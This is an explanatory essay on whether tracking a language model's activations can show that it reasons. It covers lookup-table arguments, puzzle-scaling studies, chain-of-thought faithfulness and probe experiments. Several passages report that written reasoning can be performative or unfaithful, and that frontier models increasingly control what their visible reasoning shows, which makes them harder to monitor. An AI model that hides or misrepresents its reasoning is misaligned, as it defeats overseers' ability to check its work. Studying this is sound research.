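# Can measuring a language model's activations settle whether it reasons?

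## The question and what can be measured inside a language model

A large language model is a computer program that continues text, which it learns to do by predicting what comes next in an enormous body of writing. It can answer questions, write software and prove theorems. Many recent models produce a long stretch of written working before they answer. Researchers call that working a chain of thought, and they call a model trained to produce one a reasoning model. Despite the name, people disagree about whether such a model reasons the way a person does when working through a problem.

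People who think language models reason and people who doubt it both look for evidence inside the model. As a model processes text, it computes many intermediate numbers, called activations. Researchers can record these numbers, decode them, or alter them and watch how the output changes. The term "activation tracking" covers all of this work. Some argue that it can establish whether a model reasons. Others reply that no measurement could, because the disagreement is about what reasoning is, or about how to use the word "reasoning".

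Language models' ability to solve hard mathematical problems is not in dispute. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported that in November 2026 Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, proved the hypothesis working with the company's model Claude, and that the communities around the proof-checking language Lean certified the proof a day later. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, OpenAI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September and released 706 results at once a month later.

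People disagree about the process by which language models reach their answers. In July 2026, Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* presented two researchers' views of the same success, OpenAI's proof on the unit distance problem in geometry. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI described the model as reasoning the way a human would. Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University called these "wondrous times" but suspected that reasoning models do something closer to retrieving patterns from their training text.

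### A disagreement from August 2025

In August 2025 the software engineer Sean Goedecke published *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, a response to an Arizona State University paper that had called chain-of-thought reasoning a mirage based on tests of a very small model. Goedecke criticized the experiment and also argued that whether AI reasoning is "real" is "primarily a philosophical question". In Goedecke's view, the answer depends on a clear definition of real reasoning, but philosophers have not agreed on one and every candidate quickly runs into problems, so a machine-learning paper cannot settle the question in its introduction. Goedecke suggested that readers check whether a paper that calls AI reasoning fake uses tasks that require reasoning, and whether it either assesses how well people reason or gives a tight definition.

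On Hacker News, the commenter LudwigNagasena objected to the post's word "philosophical", taking it to mean that the answer has no practical consequences. It has at least one, because if a chain of thought merely rationalises an answer that the model has already computed, there is little point in making the chain read better to humans. Another commenter, AbrahamParangi, sided with Goedecke, arguing that the question is entirely philosophical without a strict definition that the models fail and some other reasoner passes. LudwigNagasena answered that people expect practical things of reasoning and can turn those expectations into tests without committing to a theory. On this view, true reasoning could not deceive, and could not start from a leaked answer and build a justification backwards.

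The general point seems right. Chemists sorted acids from alkalis with plant dyes for two centuries before they had a good theory of either. But both proposed tests need a further rule to connect what is measured to whether the model reasons. An experimenter can find out whether a model worked backwards from a leaked answer, but this shows that the model was not reasoning only if working backwards doesn't count as reasoning. That rule is doubtful, because a lawyer whose client has already chosen the conclusion also builds the argument backwards, and few people would say that the lawyer is not reasoning. Deception is an even worse test, because lying well takes a fair amount of thought.

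Goedecke and the commenter also agreed more than their exchange suggests. Goedecke's list of interesting questions about chains of thought includes how accurately they reflect the process that produces the answer, which is what the commenter wanted to test. They disagreed about whether the word "reasoning" adds anything to the investigation.

### How a transformer produces the next word

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design from 2017. The model gpt-oss-120b is a convenient example because anyone can download its weights and OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives its dimensions.

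The program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. The list for gpt-oss-120b has 201,088 entries. Tokens need not match units of meaning. For example, GPT-4's tokenizer splits "metaphysics" into "met", "aph" and "ysics" (Millière and Buckner, 2024, *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*).

Each token then becomes a list of 2,880 numbers, which the program looks up in a table. From here on every position in the text has its own list, and the model's 36 layers work on those lists one after another. A layer has two parts. Attention carries information between positions; in "The cat slept because it was tired", it is how something about "cat" can reach the list at "it". The feedforward part works on each position separately. (In gpt-oss-120b this part consists of 128 smaller networks, of which four run for any one token.)

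Neither part replaces the list. Each reads it, computes something and adds the result back in. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream. If $x_0$ is the list from the lookup table, and $a_\ell$ and $m_\ell$ are what the attention and feedforward parts of layer $\ell$ add, then the list after the last layer is

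$$x_{36} = x_0 + \sum_{\ell=1}^{36} (a_\ell + m_\ell).$$

The residual stream carries information between layers but does no processing of its own. Layer 20 can use what layer 3 added, unless a layer in between has cancelled it by adding its negative.

After layer 36, the model converts the list at the last position into a score for each of the 201,088 tokens, and the scores into probabilities. For "The cat is on the", the token "mat" might get the highest probability. The program picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the procedure for the next one. A chain of thought is produced the same way, so the working so far is part of the input to every later step.

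The model computes with two kinds of numbers, weights and activations. The weights are the entries in the lookup table and the multipliers inside the layers, and this model has 116.8 billion of them. Training sets them through small adjustments that improve the predictions, and afterwards they stay the same whatever the user types. Activations are the numbers the model computes from a particular text using its weights, so they change with the prompt. They include the residual stream and the results each layer computes along the way.

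### A complete record and what it lacks

Anyone who has a language model's weights can record every activation exactly, for any text. In *Interpretability vs Neuroscience*, the interpretability researcher Chris Olah (2021) lists this first among the advantages of studying artificial networks rather than brains. He writes that neuroscientists can record only a limited number of cells, with limited choice of which, while the subject is shown a limited number of stimuli. A researcher with a neural network can record every neuron's response to millions of inputs, with no laboratory work. However, the companies behind the strongest models keep the weights private, so only they can record those models' activations.

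Recording a model's activations produces a lot of data. The smaller model that OpenAI released alongside gpt-oss-120b has 24 layers and the same 2,880 numbers per position. On problems from AIME, an American school mathematics contest, it writes more than 20,000 tokens of working on average. Saving the residual stream at the start and after every layer gives 72,000 numbers per token, or about 1.4 billion per problem, not counting what the layers compute internally.

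In one sense, such a record and the weights together explain the output completely, since every number in the record follows by arithmetic from earlier ones. But nobody can read off from it what the model was doing. One obstacle is that the individual numbers need not mean anything. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole residual stream, adjust the weights to match, and have a model that behaves identically with quite different numbers in its stream. After the rotation, a mixture of other numbers would do what the 1,412th number did before. They compare their task to that of a programmer who has a complete compiled program and wants to recover source code that a human can follow. For that first attempt, they chose models with at most two layers and no feedforward parts.

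Neuroscience gives a reason to expect the gap to persist. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied popular methods of neuroscientific data analysis to a classic computer chip, which engineers understand at every level. The methods found interesting structure in the data but did not meaningfully explain how the chip processes information, even though the researchers could run any experiment they liked. Recordings from real brains have improved a great deal over the past decade, but Ba (2025) observes in *Mechanistic Interpretability* that we still lack a theory linking the activity of neurons to intelligent behaviour in terms humans can understand.

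A low-level description of a language model doesn't rule out that it reasons. Millière and Buckner use the term "Redescription Fallacy" for the argument that a language model cannot have some mental capacity because it only multiplies matrices or only predicts the next token. The same argument would imply that a piano cannot produce harmony because it is only hammers hitting strings, or that a brain cannot think because it is only firing neurons. They argue that what matters is whether the small operations are organised so that, at some higher level of description, they carry out the same process as a mind does. A researcher therefore has to work out from the measured activations what process the model carries out, and then judge whether that process is reasoning.

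### From a process to a verdict

Written out, the inference has three lines.

1. Measurements show that the model has internal process P.
2. Whatever has internal process P reasons.
3. So the model reasons.

P might be "works out an intermediate result and uses it to reach the answer", or something more demanding. The second line is a bridge principle, which connects a finding about a mechanism to the claim that the model reasons. The argument is valid, so anyone who accepts both premises has to accept the conclusion. However, it can only support the conclusion that a model reasons. Showing that a model does not reason requires the converse principle, that *only* what has P reasons. Without that principle, the absence of P proves little, since there may be other ways to reason.

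Some bridge principles are easy to accept. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine whose makers had stored a sensible reply to anything a questioner might say. It would converse like an adult just by looking up replies. According to Millière and Buckner, philosophers broadly agree that this machine would not be intelligent, and so that the inner process matters as well as the behaviour. If activation tracking showed that a language model was a giant lookup table, most people would consider the question settled. Millière and Buckner hold that language models are more than that. But many different processes are more than a lookup table, and people who agree that the table isn't intelligent can still disagree about most of them.

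Suppose two engineers open a pocket calculator and key in 17 × 24. They disagree about whether the chip looks up the product in a stored table or calculates it step by step. They attach probes, and the voltages show that the chip calculates 17 × 4 = 68 and 17 × 20 = 340, then adds them to get 408. The engineers now agree about every signal in the device.

Two engineers who agree on the voltages inside a calculator can still disagree about whether it reasons, because they define reasoning differently. The first follows Quanta Magazine, which describes the basic procedure of reasoning as reaching a sound conclusion by linking intermediate steps that follow logically from each other. The calculator's answer is correct and its steps follow, so by this definition it reasons. The second follows Goedecke, for whom reasoning means considering several approaches, with the possibility of noticing a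 wrong turn and trying something else. Goedecke counts following a set algorithm as mere computation, so the second engineer concludes that the calculator does not reason. Neither engineer is mistaken about the calculator, and measuring another voltage would not settle their disagreement.

The Quanta description was presumably never meant to count calculators as reasoning. One might tighten it by requiring that the system take each step *because* it follows, though it is not obvious what that would mean for a chip. Goedecke's distinction fails to classify a short program that solves sudoku by trial and error. The program enters a digit, runs into a contradiction, goes back and tries another. It considers several options and changes course, which puts it on one side of the distinction, but it also follows a set algorithm from start to finish, which puts it on the other. Examining the program's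 internals will not help fix the definition.

Whether "does it reason?" is an empirical question depends on which premise one doubts. Those who treat it as empirical think the bridge principle is already clear enough and the open question is what goes on inside the model. Millière and Buckner lean this way. They argue that many of the core philosophical debates about neural networks "hinge at least partly" on evidence about internal mechanisms, and that general facts about the design cannot decide them, though "at least partly" leaves room for doubt about the bridge principle too. The disagreement between Bubeck and Kambhampati also looks largely empirical, since a model that retrieves patterns and a model that works through a problem ought to differ somewhere in their activations.

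Those who take the question to be philosophical think that the bridge principle needs an argument and that a person can get it wrong. Goedecke roughly holds this view. Others think the principle is a matter of convention, so nobody can get it wrong. On this view, asking whether a model reasons is like asking whether a houseboat is a house. An insurer and a tax office that both know how the houseboat floats and who sleeps in it can still classify it differently, without either misunderstanding houseboats. People likewise have to choose how far to stretch the word "reasoning", perhaps for good practical reasons, and two people who choose differently don't disagree about the model.

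The philosophical and conventional views can be hard to tell apart in practice, as an argument over the word "solve" shows. OpenAI's answer to the Navier–Stokes problem came with a formal proof in Lean and a manuscript in ordinary mathematical prose. In *After Math*, De Toffoli and Duede (2026) accept that the company produced an answer but deny that it really solved the problem, because they think a solution requires a proof that human mathematicians can understand and use. A colleague who counts any certified proof as a solution could agree with them about every line of the Lean code. De Toffoli and Duede argue from the purpose of mathematics, and they think this colleague is mistaken, not just using the word differently. A conventionalist would say that they have recommended a use for the word, which mathematicians can accept or reject.

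## What answers and written reasoning can show

People judge whether someone else is reasoning by what they say, without examining their brain. They could judge a language model the same way, by its answers to problems. The best-known argument that answers are not enough is Ned Block's lookup machine, which *Psychologism and Behaviorism* describes in enough detail for others to estimate its size.

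### A machine that only looks things up

Block's machine holds a typed conversation of up to an hour. Its programmers have listed every opening remark that a questioner could type and written one sensible reply to each. They have done the same for every possible follow-up to each reply, and so on until the hour is up. To keep the personality consistent, they might write whatever Block's imaginary Aunt Bertha would say. When the questioner types something, the machine finds the matching branch and prints the stored reply. Block says the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster" and that the credit for any good pun it makes belongs to the programmer who thought of it.

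Block compares the machine to a man called Jones, who plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves onto the other's board. Jones's brilliant moves are no evidence that he is good at chess.

Block argues that intelligence depends on a system's internal process, but that this process need not resemble ours. He imagines Martians whose psychology works quite differently from human psychology, and calls it crude chauvinism to deny that they are intelligent. He rules out one kind of process but doesn't specify which others would be enough for intelligence.

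The table would have to be enormous. Block borrowed the psychologist George Miller's estimate that English has about $10^{30}$ grammatical sentences of twenty words, and guessed that $10^{15}$ of them make sense. If the questioner types one such sentence, the table needs $10^{15}$ replies. At about 100 bytes each, a large data centre could hold them. Each further question multiplies the number of replies by $10^{15}$, so the sixth requires $10^{90}$, while the observable universe contains only about $10^{80}$ atoms. For a full hour, Block counted $10^{1500}$ strings of conversation. The computer scientist Drew McDermott allowed the questioner longer and freer remarks, and estimated the number at above $10^{17,000}$ in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (2013).

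One can also calculate how long the conversation could last from the available storage. In *Does the Turing Test Demonstrate Intelligence or Not?* (2006), Shieber started with a physical estimate that the universe can hold about $10^{120}$ bits and raised it to $10^{200}$ to be generous. English carries roughly one bit of information per character, so the number of plausible texts doubles with each character. A store of $10^{200}$ bits runs out after about 670 characters, or 140 words, which is less than a minute of speech. In *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014), Shieber also counted the time needed for communication, which shortened the limit further.

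Block had expected this objection and replied that the machine only has to be logically possible. That reply works against defining intelligence as the capacity to answer sensibly, because anyone who accepts the definition has to accept whatever satisfies it, however large. But the logical possibility of such a machine is a poor reason to doubt that an actual machine is intelligent. The open model gpt-oss-120b has about one weight for every 8,500 of Block's sensible opening sentences, so it has no room to store a reply to each one. Any physically possible system that can keep up a sensible conversation on arbitrary subjects for more than a minute must work out its replies from something far smaller than a list of them.

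Shieber's argument depends on the words "on arbitrary subjects" because it assumes that the examiner picks conversations at random from all possible ones. Under that assumption, a machine with sensible replies to less than half of them has about one chance in $10^{27}$ of doing well on three quarters of a thousand tests. Real questions are not random, since people often ask the same things and exam problems resemble older ones in the training text. A model could have stored the answers to popular questions while working out the rest. For this reason, Millière and Buckner suggest treating lookup as the null hypothesis until evidence counts against it.

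McDermott questions the one widely accepted bridge principle in this debate. He doubts that even the full lookup table is a clear case of a mindless system. Suppose someone writes a program that models a human mind, and other software mechanically converts it into a lookup table, as a compiler optimises code. Anyone who would have credited the original program with mental states needs a reason to deny them to the table.

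### Puzzles that get longer

A complete table is impossible, but a model might still rely on remembered examples far more than its answers suggest. Researchers have tried to test this with problems on which a system that reasons should perform differently from one that matches patterns. One method is to lengthen a familiar puzzle.

The most discussed study of this kind is *The Illusion of Thinking*, by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025). It tested models on four puzzles, including the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, never placing a larger disc on a smaller one. With $n$ discs this takes at least $2^n - 1$ moves, or 31 for five discs and 1,023 for ten. The researchers analysed 25 answers per model at each puzzle size and checked every move with a simulator. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the DeepSeek models could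 write up to 64,000 tokens.

Shojaee and colleagues found that ordinary models did as well as reasoning models, or better, on small puzzles. Reasoning models did better on medium ones, but past a certain size every model's accuracy fell to about zero. Near that point the reasoning models also wrote less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Putting the solution algorithm in the prompt did not help, even though following an algorithm should be easier than devising one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the five-disc Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, but failed a river-crossing puzzle that takes 11. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that larger river-crossing puzzles are rare on the web and that the model had seen few of them in training.

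The first replies concerned the experiment. *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) pointed out that the river crossing has no solution for six or more pairs of people if the boat holds three. Lawsen credits the comment largely to the model Claude Opus. Apple's team had included such cases and marked the models wrong. That was a serious mistake, but it does not explain the failure on the 11-move puzzle.

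Lawsen's other objection, about output limits, is weaker. At ten tokens per move, a 64,000-token limit leaves room for 12 discs, but Lawsen concedes that most models collapsed before nine. Lawsen says the models cut their answers short on purpose, and someone repeating the experiment did find one model writing that it would stop to keep its answer from getting too long. Lawsen also asked several models for a program that prints the 15-disc solution, and they mostly got it right, though there were few trials. But the Hanoi program is a standard textbook example, so a model could have produced it from memory.

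An accumulation of small random errors fits part of the evidence better. *A model of errors in transformers* (January 2026) asked models for the opening moves of a ten-disc Tower of Hanoi, with the disc labels shuffled so that a memorised solution would be useless. It reports the same collapse, but accuracy fell along the curve expected if such errors were accumulating. In the simplest version of this idea, a solver gets each move right with probability $p$. The shortest solution for $n$ discs takes $2^n-1$ moves, so the chance of completing it without a mistake is $p^{2^n-1}$.

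| Discs | Moves | Flawless at 99% per move | Flawless at 99.9% per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | practically never | 2% |

A solver that makes one mistake in a hundred moves will usually solve the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with five discs and almost never with ten, though it works the same way in both cases. A sudden collapse in accuracy therefore doesn't by itself show pattern matching. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested models including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro on nine puzzles and found that accuracy dropped abruptly past a certain puzzle size, often by more than 50%. They had proposed that accuracy would decline gradually if a model used genuine algorithmic reasoning and abruptly if it matched patterns. But their description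 of the Hanoi puzzle includes a formula that, they note, leads to a sharp collapse, and this formula describes a solver that applies the right procedure at every step and occasionally makes a mistake.

Accumulated slips do not explain all of the Apple study's results, such as why the models wrote less as the puzzles grew or why one of them went wrong so early in the river crossing. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that the results came from a quirk in how companies trained models that are now obsolete, and that models from GPT-5.5 onwards do not have the problem. The models in the study are indeed obsolete, and their successors have since proved conjectures that had been open for decades.

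Later models still collapse on some long tasks when they have to do all the work in text. In *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026) asked Sol 5.6 and Opus 4.8 to reconstruct a hidden formula one term at a time. The prompt gave the terms already known and 32 rows of zeros and ones. To find the next term, the model had to cancel the effect of the known terms on each row and identify the pattern that remained. A random guess had a 1 in 220 chance of being right.

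With 15 known terms, Sol was right 10 times out of 10 and Opus 6 times. With 127 known terms, each was right 3 times out of 100. When Koplow and colleagues let the models write and run code, the scores at 127 terms rose to 50 out of 50 and 49 out of 50. So the models could work out what to do and write a program to do it, but could not reliably carry out the steps themselves. This doesn't obviously count against their reasoning, since we wouldn't fault an accountant who set up the right spreadsheet but would make many mistakes doing the same sums by hand.

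This experiment also shows how much a well-designed output test can establish. Before testing any language model, the researchers simulated solvers that saw only the known terms, only the rows of data, or only part of each. None of these could do the task with 31 or more terms. A high score at 127 terms therefore means that the system combined both sources of information. It does not show how the system combined them, except that running code played some part.

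### Small models and shortcuts

Besides length, experimenters can vary how far the test problems are from the training problems. Arizona State researchers did this in the paper that called chain-of-thought reasoning a mirage and that Sean Goedecke criticised in August 2025. They trained a very small transformer from scratch on artificial letter puzzles, such as moving each letter of a string a fixed number of places along the alphabet, so they knew exactly which combinations of steps the training data included. On other combinations, the model's accuracy fell steeply, and it sometimes wrote plausible working that led to a wrong answer.

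The study shows that a transformer *can* produce reasoning-like text without a general procedure behind it, but it doesn't show whether large models do so. The model was many thousands of times smaller than the ones people argue about, and its failure may be weak evidence about models that can do far more. The researchers chose a tiny model because they could control everything it learned from. Outsiders can't do this with a commercial model because they don't know what text went into it.

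Right answers don't necessarily show how a model reached them. Quanta Magazine reports that Melanie Mitchell's group at the Santa Fe Institute found that reasoning models could score very well on a set of analogy-like visual puzzles by using "surface-level 'shortcuts'" instead of the general ideas the puzzles were meant to test.

Suppose the intended rule in a puzzle is to remove the smallest shape, and in every example the smallest shape also comes last in the file. A solver that always removes the last shape gets full marks. One extra puzzle, with the smallest shape listed first, would expose it. People can find shortcuts like this from answers alone, but they have to think of the shortcut before they can design a puzzle that catches it.

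### Reading the chain of thought

Several experiments suggest that a chain of thought is an unreliable record of the process behind a model's answer, so reading it may not remove the guesswork.

In 2025 Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State replaced a model's correct written steps with incorrect or irrelevant ones. Quanta Magazine reports that the model did no worse on a formal reasoning task. The group also found that a model trained only on correct steps sometimes wrote invalid ones and still reached the right solution. In a 2024 paper, researchers at New York University found that strings of dots could replace a readable chain of thought.

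Every extra token, even a dot, adds a position for a transformer's layers to work on, so a row of dots gives the model more room to compute. If the model writes "68", that number becomes part of the input for the next token, which carries a result from the last layer back to the first. A dot can't do this because it is the same whatever the layers have computed. Dots should therefore help with work that splits into parallel pieces, and help much less when each step needs the result of the one before.

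Researchers at Northeastern University and Berkeley studied how much the written steps of open reasoning models affect their answers. They found that 30% to 60% of the steps had "minimal causal impact" on answers to benchmark maths questions, and that removing half of the steps barely hurt performance. This is good evidence that much of the text is dispensable, but weaker evidence that those steps were for show, because checking a sum doesn't change the answer when the sum is right but would if it were wrong. By the same figures, 40% to 70% of the steps did make a difference.

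In *State over Tokens*, Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) suggest how text can be necessary for an answer without describing how the model reached it. In their thought experiment, you are solving a problem in a room with a whiteboard. Every ten seconds your memory resets to what it was when you came in, and before each reset you may add one word to the board. You would write down whatever you needed to continue after the reset, but you would have no need to record how you got it, and you might use abbreviations that mean nothing to anyone else.

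A language model is in a similar position, since it adds one token at a time. In practice the program keeps some earlier activations to save time, but it could recompute them all from the text, so only the text carries new information from one step to the next. Levy and colleagues call the text the state of the computation. Like a saved game, it lets the model continue but doesn't necessarily show how the model got there.

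Their example is the Catalan numbers, a sequence that begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. Each number comes from multiplying earlier ones in pairs and adding up the products. For the sixth number, that is

$$1\times14 + 1\times5 + 2\times2 + 5\times1 + 14\times1 = 42.$$

A program that writes out the sequence needs the earlier numbers to compute the next one, but it doesn't write down the products, and someone who saw only the list could not tell which formula produced it. The program could also add ten to each number it writes and subtract ten whenever it reads one back. It would then write 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52. A reader would think these were mistakes, but the program would still give the right answer.

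This shows that written working can be indispensable without describing the process. The text can also describe the process, as in the ordinary version, where the numbers 1, 1, 2, 5 and 14 are intermediate results. The studies that Levy and colleagues cite support the claim that reasoning text often leaves out things that influenced the answer and sometimes misleads. They don't show that it is unfaithful in general, as Levy and colleagues imply. How far a chain of thought can be trusted has to be checked case by case.

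In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without any visible reasoning. They have also become better at controlling what their written reasoning shows when asked to. If a model answers a hard problem straight away, the work can only have happened in its activations. That is a reason to examine them, but it may not work. The institute does not think that other methods can fully replace visible reasoning yet.

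### Inaccurate text and absent reasoning

These experiments leave open whether the models reason, because whether the text describes the process is a separate question from whether the process is reasoning. Quanta Magazine comes close to concluding that the models do not reason when its writer, after describing the experiments, remarks that they seem to stretch the meaning of "reasoning" past breaking point.

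A mathematician may find a proof through half-remembered analogies and rough drawings, then publish a tidy deduction that runs in the opposite direction. The mathematician certainly reasoned, even though the published text is a poor record of how they found the proof. If a pocket calculator printed each partial product as it worked, the printout would be accurate but would still not settle whether the calculator reasons.

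The experiments with altered steps count against the claim that the model reached its answer by following the meaning of the written steps. If wrong steps serve as well as right ones, the model can't have relied on their meaning, at least in the case of that model and that task. The experiments don't show what it relied on instead. Concluding that no reasoning took place requires assuming that a language model can reason only in the text.

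Kambhampati hypothesizes that reasoning models perform "approximate retrieval" from their training text, which is something between pattern matching and reasoning but closer to pattern matching. On this view, the written steps work like mumbling to oneself to jog one's memory. They add words to the input that make a useful continuation more likely, and the meaning of those words matters little. Kambhampati also argues that, given how companies train these models, describing a real solution step by step would be harder for the models than guessing the answer.

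The hypothesis explains why irrelevant steps and even dots can help. It also fits the models' rapid progress in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the results and training can reward whatever passes. Kambhampati thinks the Apple study found how far models can imitate the steps they have learned, and that newer models have pushed this limit further, mostly without learning the underlying algorithms.

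Bubeck replied that people can read the chain of thought behind OpenAI's proof on the unit distance problem and see for themselves that the model reasons like a human. This argument is weak because, as Quanta Magazine noted, OpenAI published a summary that two experts had rewritten with the help of another of its models. Even the original text would show only that the model *writes* like a human who is reasoning, which Kambhampati already accepts. Bubeck's argument from the results is stronger. The theorem was still open and nobody had written down a proof, so the model cannot have retrieved one.

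Kambhampati can answer that the model retrieves pieces and combines them, and the word "approximate" allows for that. But then part of the disagreement is about what "reasoning" means, because the same process could count as reasoning under another paper's definition and as something close to retrieval in Kambhampati's account. Koplow and colleagues describe reasoning as finding, exploring and evaluating ways to combine reusable pieces that a system has already learned. By that description, a model that combines remembered steps into a new proof may well be reasoning. Utsho and colleagues define reasoning as producing a series of valid moves from start to goal, and a program that prints a stored Hanoi solution meets that definition too.

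The rest of the disagreement is about mechanism. When a model writes a line of a proof, it may have computed an intermediate result that the next line depends on, or it may be writing the line because similar lines followed similar text in training. Both processes could produce exactly the same proof. More test problems would distinguish them only if the two hypotheses predicted different answers to some problems, and "approximate retrieval" is still too vague to identify those problems. Activations offer another way to test the hypotheses, for instance by checking whether a model has already computed its answer before it writes the first step.

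## What reading activations can show

To check whether a model has settled on an answer before it writes its first step, researchers have to predict the answer from its activations. They usually use a probe, a small classifier that takes activations as input and predicts a property they have chosen.

### How a probe works

Suppose researchers want to know whether a model's activations separate favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones. They collect a few thousand reviews, label the favourable ones 1 and the others 0, and set some aside for later. They run each review through the model and save the residual stream after one of the middle layers, at the last token. For gpt-oss-120b, this gives a list of 2,880 numbers, $h$, for each review.

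A linear probe has one weight for each of those numbers, in a list $w$, and one further number $b$. It multiplies each activation by its weight, adds up the products and $b$, and converts the total into a probability that the review is favourable:

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. For example, if there are only three activations, $h = (2, -1, 3)$, with $w = (0.5, 1, 0.5)$ and $b = -0.5$, the total is $1 - 1 + 1.5 - 0.5 = 1$, and the probe gives a probability of $\sigma(1)$, or about 73%.

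Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ until the probabilities match the labels as closely as possible, while the language model's weights stay fixed. A probe with 2,880 weights can match a small training set by luck, so the researchers test it on the reviews they set aside. If half of those are favourable, guessing gets 50% right. A score of 90% means the activations carry information about a review's tone, in a form simple enough for a weighted sum to pick out.

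### An answer before the working

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, used probes to find out when a model's answer becomes predictable. They gave four-option multiple-choice questions to gpt-oss-120b and to DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion weights, and saved the activations while the models wrote their chains of thought. They trained the probes to predict the option that the model eventually chose, using questions from MMLU-Redux, a broad test of knowledge. They then tested the probes on 528 other MMLU-Redux questions and on 157 questions from GPQA-Diamond, which requires graduate-level science.

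Ordinary linear probes, which see one token's activations at a time, were poor at predicting the model's final MMLU answer. Goodfire's *Reasoning Theater*, a summary by the company behind the study, gives their best accuracy as 31.85%, when guessing would get 25%. The researchers then used an attention probe, which combines activations from all positions in the text so far and learns how much weight to give each. Its accuracy, averaged over all points in the chain of thought, was 87.98%.

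For comparison, Boppana and colleagues interrupted the models partway and made them answer immediately. They also had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the unfinished text and judge which option, if any, it had reached. On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers matched the final answer long before Gemini could find it in the text. In one history question, the probe assigned high confidence to the right option before the prompt ended, but the model then wrote that it needed to recall the term and considered each option several times.

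On GPQA, by contrast, all three methods started near chance with DeepSeek-R1 and improved together. The researchers measured the difference in rate of improvement between the probe, which reads the activations, and Gemini, which reads the text. A difference of zero means the two improved at the same rate. For DeepSeek-R1 the difference was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA. For gpt-oss-120b it was 0.435 on MMLU and 0.227 on GPQA, a much smaller gap between the benchmarks.

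Boppana and colleagues call the text "performative" when the model goes on deliberating after its answer has become predictable, and "genuine" reasoning when the answer becomes more predictable as the text develops. Goodfire adds that "performative" does not imply deception. Stopping DeepSeek-R1 once the probe predicted its answer with 95% confidence cut token use on MMLU by 68% and kept 96.7% of the usual accuracy. So on easy questions, the model doesn't use much of its written working to reach its answer, and activations can reveal this when the text doesn't.

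It is less clear that the activations show where reasoning takes place. A doctor may recognise measles at a glance and then explain the symptoms to a student. The explanation came after the diagnosis, but the diagnosis could have been either recall or a very quick inference. The same is true of the early MMLU answers. The researchers think these are mostly recall, which is plausible for that test, but the probe predicts only which option the model will choose.

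Probes can also identify which steps in a chain of thought are important. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, a 2026 conference paper, reports that activations indicate this better than the text does, even before the model has written the later steps.

### Information that a model may not use

A probe can decode information from a model's activations that plays no part in producing the output, just as the mud on a walker's boots can carry information about the route even though the walker doesn't use it to navigate.

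In *AI interpretability has the same problems as philosophy of mind*, Goedecke raises the worry that a sufficiently clever probe will find concepts that the model lacks.

Goedecke would trust a probe less the more sophisticated it is. Suppose someone who reads no German looks at a page of it while a mind-reader who knows the language watches their brain. The brain responds to each combination of letters, so the mind-reader can combine those responses into a pattern that occurs whenever the page shows a German verb, but only the mind-reader knows which words are verbs. Goedecke compares crediting the reader's brain with that knowledge to claiming that an endless row of zeros encodes the prime numbers because one can pick out the zeros in the prime-numbered places.

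Researchers guard against this by keeping probes simple, and they have a standard way to check whether a probe is simple enough. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, a language model of an older design. They then randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags, so that "dog" might always have tag 17, and trained the same kinds of probe to predict those tags. ELMo cannot have learned anything about random tags, so a probe can predict them only by memorising each word's tag.

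| Probe | Real parts of speech | Random tags | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 points |
| With one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 points |

The two probes look equally good on the real task. But the probe with a hidden layer, a small neural network, does almost as well when there is nothing to find, so its 97.3% is weak evidence about ELMo. Even the linear probe memorised a great deal.

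Later researchers criticised the control. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that fixing one tag per word removes the ambiguity of real language, in which "run" can be a noun or a verb, and may leave a fairly trivial task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on random tags was substantially lower with a random language model than with a trained one, so the score depends on the activations as well as on the probe. The control is still in use, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, describes it as a baseline for probe results.

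Random tags also expose only probes that memorise lists. A probe that had learned enough German to identify verbs itself, but memorised poorly, would do well on verbs and badly on random tags, and so would pass.

Another control is to randomise the language model. The idea comes from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time identified parts of the salmon's brain that predicted the emotions in the pictures, because it tested many places at once without correcting for chance matches.

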